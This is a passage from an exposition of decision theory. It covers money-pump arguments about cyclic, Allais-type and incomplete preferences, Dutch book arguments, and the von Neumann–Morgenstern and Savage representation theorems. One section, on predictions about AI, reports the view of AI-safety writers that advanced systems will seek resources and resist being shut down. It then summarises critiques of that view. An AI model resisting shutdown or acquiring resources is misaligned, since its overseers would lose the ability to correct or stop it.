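3. If she refuses again, she may swap London for Singapore at no charge.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps London without paying. But at the third offer she would take Singapore. At the second, she would therefore be choosing between Dubai and Singapore, and would take Dubai. At the first, she is therefore choosing between Dubai and London with $1 less, so she pays the dollar.

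Gustafsson shows that she needs to trust herself only at points she could reach without a mistake. Suppose she could reach the third offer without a mistake. At the second offer, she would foresee that she would choose Singapore at the third, so refusing Dubai would have been a mistake. Hence she can reach the third offer only by making a mistake. Now suppose she could reach the second offer without a mistake. She would take Dubai there, but she prefers London with $1 less to Dubai, so refusing the first offer would have been a mistake. She must therefore accept the first offer. If small changes in her wealth don't alter her preferences, the dealer can add earlier rounds until she pays more than $1,000,000.

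One could defend paying the dollar as sensible, since she could not rely on herself to turn down the later swaps. Gustafsson agrees, and criticizes her preferences rather than her choice, because the cycle in them stops her from keeping London.

### Sticking to a plan

The traveller could also decide at the outset to refuse every offer, and then do so. The philosopher Ned McClennen called this resolute choice, and in 1990 he argued that it is a better policy than backward induction. A resolute agent considers the outcomes of all her possible plans, picks a plan whose outcome is worth choosing, and carries it out.

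Rabinowicz points out that this helps only if some outcome is worth choosing. Whichever of the three cities the traveller considers, she prefers another. If none is therefore worth choosing, she has no plan to be resolute about. But she might still regard all three as equally good choices when all are available, even though she has a preference between any two. McClennen's theory assumes that at least one outcome is always worth choosing.

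Defenders of resolute choice also have to explain what she does when she is offered Singapore and prefers it to London. Gustafsson considers several explanations. She might refuse Singapore despite preferring it, but this would be irrational because her preferences are supposed to reflect everything she cares about. Adopting the plan might change her preferences so that she no longer wants Singapore, but then she escapes the pump only by giving up the cycle, which is what defenders of the money-pump argument recommend. Or she might care about keeping to the plan for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational too, because whatever reasons she had for adopting the plan no longer apply, and having adopted it is not in itself a reason to follow it.

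These replies rely on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at a given point depends only on what can still happen from there. His argument for coherence across a series of choices therefore requires the agent to make each choice without regard to earlier ones. Defenders of resolute choice reject decision-tree separability.

Rabinowicz takes a middle position, accepting that the traveller is exploitable but doubting that this proves her irrational. Suppose a couple share their money and each can trade the tickets. The wife prefers Singapore to London and London to Dubai, and the husband prefers Dubai to Singapore. The dealer gives her Singapore for London, then gives him Dubai for Singapore, then gives her London for Dubai. They end up with London again and are $3 poorer, although neither has cyclic preferences and each trade was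 rational for the person who made it. Coordinating would be good for the couple, but rationality does not require it of either of them. Similarly, Rabinowicz thinks a single person's control over her later choices is a valuable ability that people have to different degrees, and that lacking it is not a failure of reason.

The comparison works better as an excuse for people whose preferences change than for the traveller, whose preferences stay the same. Another reason for doubt, from Rabinowicz, is that an attitude can be well grounded even if it leaves someone open to exploitation. For example, a person who expects to be brainwashed has good reason to distrust her future beliefs, and a bookmaker can profit from that distrust. If cyclic preferences can be well grounded too, as they may be when options differ in many respects, the loss of $3 does not settle whether they are rational. Johanna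 Thoma objects instead that the argument rests on an equivocation. Her objection depends on what kind of reason there is to be coherent.

Step 5 must also be narrow, or it will imply that ordinary people are irrational. Suppose a dealer offers an agent more and more money in an endless series of trades. She may stop at any point and keep what she has received, but if she accepts every offer, she must return it all and pay extra. Continuing always looks better than stopping, so anyone who likes money seems bound to lose. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require her to accept every offer, since she would then foresee the loss and refuse the first. But wherever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later. He therefore counts it as a sign of irrationality to pay for what one could have kept, but not to miss a sure gain.

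### A sequential version of Allais's problem

Gustafsson gives an example similar to Allais's lotteries, the standard test of independence. Someone prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing either way and $3 million is the bigger prize. The second pair is the first with the same one-in-three chance of nothing added to each option, so independence requires her to rank both pairs the same way.

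A die and a coin turn this into a series of choices. She holds a ticket that entitles her to toss a coin for $3 million if the die shows 1 to 4, and to nothing if it shows 5 or 6. Her chance of winning is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The dealer makes up to two offers:

1. Before the roll, she may pay $10 to keep the ticket and hear no more offers.
2. If she refuses and the die shows 1 to 4, she may exchange the coin toss for $1 million.

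She knows that she would accept the million, since she prefers it to the toss. Refusing to pay would therefore give her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She would rather have a one-in-three chance of $3 million, even at a cost of $10, so she pays to prevent a swap that she would later want to make. If she had refused both offers, she would have had the same chance for free, so she is $10 worse off however the die and the coin fall.

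A resolute agent is in a stronger position here than in the case of the three cities, because she starts out preferring one plan, refusing both offers, to every other plan. To carry it out, she must turn down $1 million that she would rather have than the toss. Gustafsson considers this irrational, while McClennen's defenders consider it a sensible way of getting what she wanted at the start.

The original Allais preferences require a longer pump and one more assumption about gambles, which is that a rational agent prefers a gamble to another with the same probabilities in which each outcome is slightly worse. This assumption should be acceptable even to people who dislike risk, and neither of the two Allais preferences violates it on its own.

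### Incomplete preferences

A person with incomplete preferences may neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, gives the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg. If she still prefers neither with the dollar added, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap.

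In a pump that Thornley credits to Ruth Chang, the agent begins with the egg. The dealer offers to swap it for the album and, if she accepts, offers to swap back if she pays him $1. She may accept the first swap because she does not prefer the egg to the album, and the second because she does not prefer the album to the egg at a cost of $1. If she accepts both, she ends up with the egg she started with and $1 less.

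However, nothing in her preferences forces her to accept either swap. She may stop with the album, in which case the dealer has merely exchanged one object for another. Gustafsson therefore looks for a pump that leaves her no choice. He first argues that the initial swap is a mistake:

1. Making both swaps is irrational, since she pays for something she could have kept.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
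3. The second swap is not irrational. She no longer has the egg, so only the album and the egg minus $1 matter, and she prefers neither.
4. So the first swap is irrational if she goes on to make the second.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent in fact does later. So the first swap is irrational in any case.

In general, she should not give up an option for a later choice that might leave her with a worse version of it, unless that choice also offers something she prefers to the original option. Gustafsson then uses this caution against her. She has the egg, and the series of offers ends as soon as she accepts one.

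| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg, $1 poorer | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg, $2 poorer | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Album | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Album, $1 poorer | Egg |

At offer 4 she might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with the album minus $1, and could not get her anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept it. At offer 2 she might again accept or refuse, because she has a gap between the album and the egg minus $2. Refusing offer 1 could therefore cost her $2, and could not get her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. So she accepts offer 1 and pays $1, although she could have kept the egg without paying.

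### Thornley's policy

Thornley replies that she can avoid all this by never choosing an option if she has already turned down one she prefers to it. Once she has given up the egg for the album, she will not accept the egg minus $1. In the series of four offers, she can refuse the first two and then either take the album or go on and keep the egg, without paying anything.

The policy also never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can use backward induction. Suppose she turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because she prefers A to B, but she prefers B to C. By transitivity she also prefers A to C, so she would have foreseen that she would be left with two options worse than A, and she would have kept A.

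Gustafsson considers a nearly identical policy, on which an agent follows her plan as long as she does not prefer to depart from it. He grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but he sees no reason to think it does. He argues that once the egg is gone, she does not prefer the album to the egg minus $1, and it no longer matters that she used to have the egg. Thornley answers that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while he himself is asking whether a capable agent with incomplete preferences will in fact lose money. Such an agent can adopt the policy because it is useful, whether or not departing from it would be irrational.

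Thornley attributes a simpler policy to John Wentworth, which is to trade only for something one strictly prefers. An agent who followed it would never lose the dollar, but she could miss a gain. If the dealer offered her the album for her egg, and then the egg plus $1 for the album, she would refuse the first swap and so never get the extra dollar.

Thornley's policy requires the agent to remember what she has turned down, and the proof that it never conflicts with her preferences assumes that she knows which options will come later. A comment on the post *Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023) describes a woman who turns down her first suitor, finds every later one worse, refuses them all because of the policy, and never marries. If she has a gap between marriage and remaining single, she has not chosen a dominated option. But the proof does not cover her, because she did not know who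 the later suitors would be, and the policy may have kept her from a marriage she wanted.

One can also object that following the policy amounts to being coherent. An agent who has exchanged the egg for the album and then refuses the egg minus $1 acts just like someone who prefers the album. How far the objection holds depends on what counts as "already turned down". Suppose she has a gap between trips to Boston and Austin, and adding $1 to either trip doesn't make her prefer it. On Monday she takes Boston over Austin plus $1, and on Tuesday she takes Austin over Boston plus $1. She now has both trips, but the opposite choices would have given her $2 as well. If the policy starts afresh with each decision problem, it permits this loss. If it covers everything she has ever turned down, it prevents the loss, because she turned down Austin plus $1 on Monday and so can't take Austin alone on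 Tuesday. Her choices are then consistent across problems, although her preferences still contain the gap. The objection is therefore right about this lifelong version of the policy, at least as far as her behaviour goes, but it does not show that she must rank Boston against Austin before she chooses.

### The missing theorem and predictions about AI

This exchange arose from predictions about advanced AI systems. Stephen Omohundro and later writers on AI safety argued that any agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, and that sufficiently advanced systems will avoid these. They concluded that such systems will behave as expected utility maximizers, and many expected the systems to seek resources and resist being shut down. They often cited "coherence theorems" in support.

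According to Thornley, no theorem shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Some of the theorems people cite connect expected utility with axioms such as completeness and don't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments concern exploitation directly, but they rest on substantive assumptions that one can deny, so their conclusions are not theorems.

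In the comments, one critic called the title plainly wrong because the cited results are real theorems about a kind of coherence. The critic also asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley replied that he was using the term as earlier writers had defined it. The disagreement about the word does not affect his main point, because a theorem that assumes completeness cannot show that agents need complete preferences.

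*Let's look for coherence theorems* turns the disputed claim into a precise conjecture and refutes it. The conjecture is that, in one-player games with an unlimited number of turns, a strategy is dominated by another strategy unless it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities and some utilities that respect the ranking of outcomes.

In the counterexample, there is a hidden whole number. The player may pass, or choose a number herself by pressing a button that many times. If she chooses the hidden number she loses, and if she chooses any other she wins. She prefers winning to passing and passing to losing. Passing is not dominated, because every number she could choose might be the hidden one. But passing does not maximize expected utility either. Let winning be better than passing by a, and losing worse than passing by b. If p is the probability that the hidden number is k, then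 choosing k rather than passing changes her expected utility by

(1 − p) × a − p × b

This is positive whenever p is less than a/(a + b). If losing is 999 times as bad as winning is good, p must be below 1/1,000. Because there are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, some number always has a low enough probability. So whatever her probabilities and utilities, some number is a better choice than passing.

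The counterexample refutes the general conjecture, but it depends on having infinitely many numbers. According to the post, the conjecture is true for games in which only the first move matters, and whether it is true for games with a fixed maximum length is an open question. A commenter adds that someone who always passes turns down bets at any odds just because she could lose. Few people would call her strategy good, even though it is undominated.

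Adam Bales examines the prediction about AI in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*. According to Harris's summary, he rejects three claims that would together make the behaviour of future systems predictable: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what expected utility maximizers will do. Even if all of Gustafsson's pumps work, the support for the second claim has a gap concerning the axiom of continuity.

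Continuity requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other such gamble. Someone violates it if she prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death for the second bar. Gustafsson shows that such a person would pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk. He calls this almost a money-pump argument, because she does get a slightly lower risk for her money.

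### Which axioms the pumps support

All of Gustafsson's full pumps assume that the agent uses backward induction, that her past choices do not affect what is rational for her now, and that steps 5 and 6 of the original argument hold. All except the pump for completeness also assume step 2, that an agent who prefers one option to another would pay something to get it. The arguments for some axioms need further assumptions.

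| Requirement | Gustafsson's support for it | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles | A full pump | None |
| No reversals like the one between $1 million and $3 million | A full pump | None |
| Completeness | A full pump | Caution about swaps such as the egg for the album, and gaps that a small loss on either side leaves open |
| Transitivity, including cases of indifference | A full pump, after turning the violation into a cycle | Completeness, and either that any small loss breaks a tie or a principle about dominated gambles |
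| Independence in full | A full pump | Completeness, transitivity, and that improving one prize improves a lottery |
| Continuity | Almost a pump | Completeness, transitivity, independence, and that paying a fixed sum for a vanishingly small benefit is irrational |

If Thornley is right about completeness, the arguments for full transitivity, full independence and continuity also fail, but the money pumps against cycles and simple reversals remain. His policy doesn't help the traveller with the three cities, because she pays her dollar at the first offer, before she has turned anything down.

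The pumps also rest on assumptions about the decision problems. Someone must be able to offer the options one after another, which may be impossible for some outcomes. The agent must know the whole series in advance, and her preferences must stay the same throughout. Gustafsson does not assume that anyone is likely to face such a series. Given step 6, the dealer only has to be possible, because he thinks a person's rationality should not depend on whom she happens to meet. He adds that the argument is not meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful. For someone who asks whether coherence would leave her better off, it matters a great deal how often such dealers appear and whether she could walk away.

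The assumption of fixed preferences also limits how far the argument applies to the students with the two job offers. A student who named $40,000 in the matching task would give up as much as $3,500 in salary to move from Job B to Job A, if she thought about the move in the same way. In a straight choice, she would then pay something to go back to Job B. An employer who alternated between the two forms of question could exploit her, but only while she kept forming a new preference to suit each question. Gustafsson's argument applies to her only if she holds both preferences at once.

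## Dutch books and representation theorems

A Dutch book exploits an agent's beliefs much as a money pump exploits its preferences. It is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's credences but together lose the agent money whatever happens. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also a credence of 0.6 that it won't. By her credences, $0.60 is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells her both bets at that price, she pays $1.20 and gets back $1, so she loses $0.20 whether or not it rains.

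| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain, bought for $0.60 | Gains $0.40 | Loses $0.60 |
| Bet on no rain, bought for $0.60 | Loses $0.60 | Gains $0.40 |
| Both bets | Loses $0.20 | Loses $0.20 |

If her credences were too low, say 0.4 in each, the bookmaker would buy the same bets from her. She would receive $0.80 and pay out $1. Even a small mismatch leads to a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credences of 0.51 and 0.51 cost the bettor two cents.

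Each purchase is a separate decision problem, and neither looks like a mistake by itself. A credence of 0.6 in rain is a good reason to pack an umbrella, just as 0.6 in no rain is a good reason to plan a picnic. The loss appears only when the two purchases are combined, so the argument bears directly on coherence across decision problems.

### De Finetti's theorem and its converse

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the argument goes back to Ramsey, who mentioned only in passing that a bookmaker could exploit someone with incoherent credences. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved the general result. It concerns three rules, where c(A) is a person's credence in A:

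1. c(A) = 0 if A is necessarily false.
2. c(A) = 1 if A is necessarily true.
3. c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

De Finetti's theorem states that if her credences break any of these rules, there is a set of bets, each at a price that her credences make fair, on which she loses money in every possible case. She may be the seller of some of these bets. Suppose it can't both rain and snow tomorrow, and her credences are 0.3 in rain, 0.2 in snow, and 0.6 in "rain or snow". She buys a $1 bet on "rain or snow" for $0.60 and sells separate $1 bets on rain and on snow for $0.30 and $0.20, which leaves her $0.10 down. If it rains or snows, she collects $1 on the first bet and pays $1 on one of the others. If it does neither, no bet pays out. She loses $0.10 in every case.

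The converse states that if her credences obey all three rules, no such set of bets exists. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes that this is easy to show by considering expectations. If she buys a $1 bet at a price p equal to her credence, her expected gain is

p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−p) = 0

When her credences obey the rules, the expected gain from several bets is the sum of their expected gains. Each bet at a price she considers fair has an expected gain of 0, so a set of such bets does too. A set of bets that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain, so she would not consider all of its prices fair. Without the converse, the threat of a Dutch book would be no reason to be coherent, since coherent people might face the same threat.

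The theorem covers only the credences a person holds at one time. Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that someone can replace her old probabilities with unrelated new ones, and no book based on the new ones will work against her if they also obey the rules. Other philosophers have since looked for sets of bets, spread over time, that would guarantee her a loss.

### The argument in three parts

Richard Pettigrew sets out the argument in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*. "Probabilism" is the view that rational credences obey the three rules. His version has three premises:

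1. Ramsey's Thesis: if a bet pays S when X is true and nothing otherwise, rationality requires a person to buy it for any price below c(X) × S and to refuse it at any price above that. At exactly c(X) × S, she may do either.
2. The Dutch Book Theorem: if her credences break the rules, there are bets that Ramsey's Thesis requires her to accept and that together are certain to lose money.
3. The Domination Thesis: credences are irrational if they require a series of choices that is certain to leave her worse off than another series she could have chosen.

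The argument is valid, and the second premise is mathematical, so a critic has to reject the first or the third. Ramsey's Thesis also covers selling, because S and the price can be negative. It assumes that the person is neutral about risk and that every extra dollar is worth the same to her. Pettigrew grants that neither assumption is realistic.

### Declining to bet

The woman with the two credences of 0.6 could refuse to bet. Her credences make her indifferent to the bets at $0.60 each, but if the bookmaker charges $0.59, both look favourable to her, and she still loses $0.18 by taking them. Even then she may refuse, because she dislikes gambling or notices that she is about to pay more than $1 for a certain $1.

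Ramsey granted that money bets measure belief inexactly, partly because a person may have a special reluctance to bet. He still based his theory on betting, because in a broad sense people bet all their lives. Someone who walks to the station is betting that the train will run, and would stay at home if her credence in that were low enough. This explains why credences should guide action even outside casinos, but not why a woman who can see both offers has to judge each separately.

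According to *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), the Dutch book argument relies on a premise sometimes called the Package Principle, which states that if an agent ought to pay x for one bet and y for another, she ought to pay x + y for both. Frederic Schick, who also objected to money pumps, denied that the values of bets must add up like this. Many other things have values that don't add up. A left shoe and a right shoe are each nearly worthless alone, and a second copy of today's newspaper adds no value to the first.

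The woman could therefore value either bet at $0.60 on its own and the pair at $1. If the bookmaker offered them in turn, she would pay $0.60 for the first and at most $0.40 for the second, so she would avoid a guaranteed loss. Her price for the second bet would then depend on whether she already owned the first, although owning the first doesn't change what the second pays in any weather. A shoe is worth more to someone who has the other one, but it is hard to see why owning one small bet should change the value of another.

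Schick's objection still has force as a point about the argument. If the agent's credences were coherent and every dollar were worth the same to her, the Package Principle would follow from expected utility theory. Since her credences are incoherent, the principle needs separate support. The principle itself requires valuations in separate decision problems to fit together, so someone who doubts that requirement has no reason to grant the principle. In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Brad Armendt does not claim that everyone must accept the argument's conclusion, but he finds more value in the argument than most of its critics do.

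### Whether incoherent credences recommend the losing bets

Brian Hedden objects to Ramsey's Thesis itself. He argues that a person should maximize expected utility even when her credences are incoherent. Ramsey's Thesis sometimes recommends the opposite. In Pettigrew's illustration, Cináed has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.2 that it won't. Someone offers him £65 to take on a bet in which he must pay out £100 if it rains. Ramsey's Thesis makes £60 the fair price, so he has to accept. But the expected utility of accepting is

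0.6 × (65 − 100) + 0.2 × 65 = −21 + 13 = −8

Refusing has an expected utility of 0, so on Hedden's view he should refuse.

The same calculation protects the woman with credences of 0.6 and 0.6. If she pays $0.60 for the bet on rain, her expected gain is

0.6 × 0.40 + 0.6 × (−0.60) = −0.12

She should refuse that bet, and the other one for the same reason. The most she should pay for either is $0.50, and at that price the two bets together cost $1 and return $1.

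One of Pettigrew's two replies is that both methods of pricing a bet are intuitively reasonable, so an incoherent person may use either. Her credences then permit, but don't require, choices that guarantee a loss, and Pettigrew thinks this is enough to make the credences irrational.

His other reply accepts Hedden's method and looks for a different kind of bad choice. Suppose the woman has a credence of 1 in whatever is certain and has to choose between two options. Option A pays $110 for certain. Option B pays $100 if it rains and $101 if it doesn't.

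EU(A) = 1 × 110 = 110

EU(B) = 0.6 × 100 + 0.6 × 101 = 120.6

She chooses B, although A pays more in any weather. She has taken a dominated option, even though nobody has sold her a bet. Pettigrew proves that someone who uses Hedden's method always ranks an option above any other that is worse in every state if and only if her credences are probabilities, or probabilities all multiplied by the same positive number below 1.

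That leaves people such as Cináed, whose credences could be the probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 multiplied by 0.8. Pettigrew deals with them by describing Dima and Esther, who both have a credence of 0 that it won't rain, while their credences that it will rain are 0.01 and 0.99 respectively. By Hedden's method, both should pay £99 for a bet that pays £100 if it rains, because neither gives any weight to losing. Surely Dima may refuse because she thinks rain very unlikely. Pettigrew concludes that Ramsey's Thesis is right at least for bets on a proposition whose negation has a credence of 0. This is all he needs, since by the thesis, someone whose credence in a certainty is only 0.8 should accept £80 in return for promising to pay £100 no matter what.

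Option B is a mistake within a single decision, so Pettigrew's second reply supports local coherence. The reply does not apply to a woman who uses different credences in different decisions. Suppose she gives rain 0.6 and no rain 0.4 when deciding about her umbrella, and reverses the numbers when planning her picnic. Each pair obeys the rules, so she never takes a dominated option in either decision. But Hedden's method no longer protects her from the bookmaker, because it makes $0.60 a fair price for a bet on rain when she thinks about her umbrella and for a bet on no rain when she thinks about her picnic. The original Dutch book therefore works again. Only her two choices together are dominated, so the case against her depends on applying the Domination Thesis to choices from separate decision problems.

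### The book as a sign of inconsistency

Few people will ever meet a bookmaker who knows their credences and can offer bets on all of them. If the point of the Dutch book argument is to avoid sure losses, it gives most people only a weak reason to be coherent, and no reason to someone who doesn't care about money.

Ramsey also wrote that if someone's credences broke the laws of probability, her choices would depend on the precise form in which she received the options, which he called absurd. He added the remark about the bookmaker almost as an afterthought, and philosophers still dispute what he meant it to show. Brian Skyrms developed the idea that the bookmaker only reveals an inconsistency. The woman values the two bets at a total of $1.20 when she considers them separately, but she values a promise of $1 in any weather at $1. The two bets together amount to that promise, so she puts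 two values on the same thing, much as the students did with ten days of vacation.

This reading avoids the objection that she may decline to bet, because she has the two valuations whether or not she bets. Schick's objection still applies, since she has only one valuation of the pair if she values it at $1 because she sees what it pays.

Christensen also objects that someone who values the same bets in two different ways has inconsistent preferences, but doesn't necessarily have anything wrong with her beliefs. Ramsey and de Finetti could ignore this gap because they tried to define credences in terms of betting behaviour. Christensen rejects that definition. On his view, a credence of 0.6 in rain sanctions certain odds as fair, even if the person has no interest in money and would never bet. If her credences sanction a set of bets that logically guarantees a loss, he considers those credences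 defective as beliefs.

The readings support different standards of rationality. The threat of losing money concerns instrumental rationality, and it matters only as far as such bets come up and the agent wants the money. The double valuation that Ramsey and Skyrms describe is a structural fault in her preferences, while Christensen describes one in her beliefs. The Dutch book argument doesn't show, on any of these readings, that a credence fits the evidence. Someone who looks at a clear sky and has a credence of 0.99 in rain and 0.01 in no rain is safe from every Dutch book.

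### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Representation theorems begin with a person's preferences and do not need anyone to exploit them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version concerns a set of outcomes and every lottery that gives probabilities to finitely many of them. Let L ≽ M mean that the person likes L at least as much as M, and L ≻ M that she prefers L. Let pL + (1 − p)N be the lottery that gives her lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise. The theorem uses four axioms, which apply to all lotteries L, M and N:

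1. Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N.
4. Independence: for every p strictly between 0 and 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

The theorem states that her preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that

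L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(x) × u(x) ≥ Σ M(x) × u(x)

Here L(x) is the probability of outcome x under L. Any other function that fits her preferences in this way has the form a × u + b, where a is positive.

A traveller without cyclic preferences illustrates the proof. She likes London best, then Dubai, then Singapore, so we can set u(London) = 1 and u(Singapore) = 0. Completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence guarantee a probability at which she is indifferent between Dubai for certain and a gamble that gives her London with that probability and Singapore otherwise. If that probability is 0.7, then u(Dubai) = 0.7. By independence, she can replace Dubai with this gamble in any lottery without making it better or worse. An even chance of Dubai or Singapore then becomes a 0.35 chance of London and a 0.65 chance of Singapore. Every lottery reduces in the same way to some chance of London,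 which equals its expected utility, and she prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage (1954) derived them from preferences as well. In his theory, an act is any assignment of consequences to states, and the person ranks all acts. The main axioms require that:

- her ranking of acts is complete and transitive;
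- states in which two acts have the same consequence make no difference to which one she prefers, which is Savage's counterpart of independence;
- she ranks consequences in the same order whatever the state;
- if she would rather stake one prize on rain than on snow, she would rather stake any other prize on rain too.

Further technical axioms require, among other things, that she can divide the states ever more finely. If she obeys all the axioms, exactly one probability function, combined with a suitable utility function, yields expected utilities that match her preferences. As before, the utility function is fixed except for its zero point and unit. If she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, the probability function gives that event the higher probability.

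### What the theorems take for granted

Both theorems require preferences about a vast number of options that nobody will ever face. If owning a donkey is one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's outcomes, the traveller must rank a lottery with a 37% chance of the donkey and a 63% chance of London. Savage counts any assignment of consequences to states as an act, so the walker with the umbrella must rank even barely imaginable acts, such as one that leaves her soaked by rain on a dry day. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, mention critics who think the more technical axioms make unrealistic demands on real people.

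The theorems therefore cannot show that a person ought to be coherent across all her decisions, because they start from a single ranking of every lottery or act and describe what follows if that ranking obeys the axioms. Kim defines global coherence as the demand for such a ranking.

One can also apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to a single decision problem, by including only the outcomes that matter there and the lotteries over them. The axioms then require less of the agent, but they no longer connect one problem with another. Applied separately to the choice task and the matching task, for example, they allow a student to value a day of vacation at $250 in the first and $850 in the second.

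| Task | Value of Job A | Value of Job B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, at $250 a day | $31,500 + 15 × $250 = $35,250 | $36,500 + 5 × $250 = $37,750 | Job B |
| Matching, at $850 a day | $31,500 + 15 × $850 = $44,250 | $36,500 + 5 × $850 = $40,750 | Job A |

If she ranks lotteries by the expected value of these totals, her preferences obey all four axioms in each task, and the theorem provides a utility function for each. The theorem does not require the two functions to agree. We would find a violation only if we assumed that one ranking ought to serve for both tasks, and a defender of cross-problem coherence has to justify that assumption.

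### Describing an agent "as if" she maximizes expected utility

Meacham and Weisberg argue that representation theorems show only that people whose preferences obey the axioms can be described as having probabilistic credences and maximizing expected utility. A bank machine can likewise be described as a tireless human teller, though it isn't one. They therefore reject the inference, made by many philosophers, that if people's preferences should obey the axioms everywhere, people ought to have probabilistic credences and maximize expected utility.

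In one of their examples, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences stay the same, so although he now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how, he still prefers the act that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe his mind. In another example, Jones would maximize his expected utility by drinking a glass of whisky, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. If his preferences match those of some puritan who maximizes expected utility, they obey the axioms, so Jones is coherent in the theorem's sense even though he does worse by his own standards than if he drank the whisky.

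The inference would work with a further premise, which Meacham and Weisberg call Representation Accuracy. It states that when an agent's preferences fit a unique pair of probability and utility functions, those functions describe her actual credences and utilities. They argue that the premise fails on either of two interpretations. If it is a claim about psychology, there is no evidence for it. If it is true by definition, everyone who has "credences" and "utilities" in the defined sense already maximizes expected utility, and the advice to do so is empty. Their earlier draft, *Rejecting Representationalism*, adds that the inference may be invalid even with the premise. If a driver ought to wear a seat belt, and will drive faster if she wears one, it doesn't follow that she ought to drive faster.

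A defender could settle for the weaker conclusion that people ought to act as if they maximized expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorem would then add nothing, because acting this way just means having preferences that obey the axioms, and the argument already assumes that people should have such preferences.

Christensen tries to connect preferences with credences by a rule of rationality. If someone is more confident of rain than of snow, she ought to prefer staking a prize on rain. He argues that when her preferences obey the axioms, only probabilistic credences will satisfy this rule. Meacham and Weisberg answer with a counterexample. Let p be the probability function that fits her preferences, and let her actual credences be

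f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2

with infinity in place of f(1). Probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 become −1, 0, 2 and 8. The order is the same, so she stakes her prizes on the same events and satisfies Christensen's rule, but her credences break every law of probability.

Lyle Zynda accepts that such alternatives fit a person's preferences equally well. He suggests that they are different notations for one state of mind, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are for temperature. On his view, only the order of her credences is real, because that is all the notations share. Coherence then requires only that the order makes sense, for example that adding the same possibility to two others, when it is incompatible with both, doesn't change which she thinks more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this view leaves out too much, because it doesn't allow us to say that she thinks rain much more likely than snow, or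 that she is more confident of rain than her neighbour is. In a draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Edward Elliott asks when two representations are equivalent. He argues that without an answer it is unclear what it means to represent credences as probabilities at all.

In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Kenny Easwaran instead treats probabilities and utilities as given and tries to justify a form of decision theory from the rule against preferring dominated acts. This makes the benefit of following the theory easier to see, because an act that is better in every state leaves a person better off whatever happens.

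### Redescribing the outcomes

The axioms apply to outcomes under some description, and a more detailed description can make an apparent violation disappear. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. One could say that these people enjoy a bargain, so that getting one is part of the outcome at the grocery store. But if everything that motivates a person counts as part of her utility, the claim that she maximizes utility becomes trivial.

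The traveller with cyclic preferences can use the same method. Suppose she compares the cities in three separate choices, and we describe each outcome as the city she chose together with the one she turned down.

| Choice | What she takes | What she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| London or Dubai | London, having turned down Dubai: utility 1 | Dubai, having turned down London: utility 0 |
| Dubai or Singapore | Dubai, having turned down Singapore: utility 1 | Singapore, having turned down Dubai: utility 0 |
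| Singapore or London | Singapore, having turned down London: utility 1 | London, having turned down Singapore: utility 0 |

There are now six outcomes instead of three, and no outcome appears in more than one choice. Her preferences no longer form a cycle, and she maximizes utility every time. This would work for any pattern of choices between pairs. A student who reversed her preference between the jobs could likewise say that Job B in a choice task is a different outcome from Job B in a matching task. With no limit on redescription, anything a person did in separate decision problems would count as coherent.

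A drawback of the new description is that a complete ranking must include a preference between "London, having turned down Dubai" and "Dubai, having turned down Singapore". She could never face that choice, because if the options were London and Dubai, taking Dubai would mean turning down London, not Singapore.

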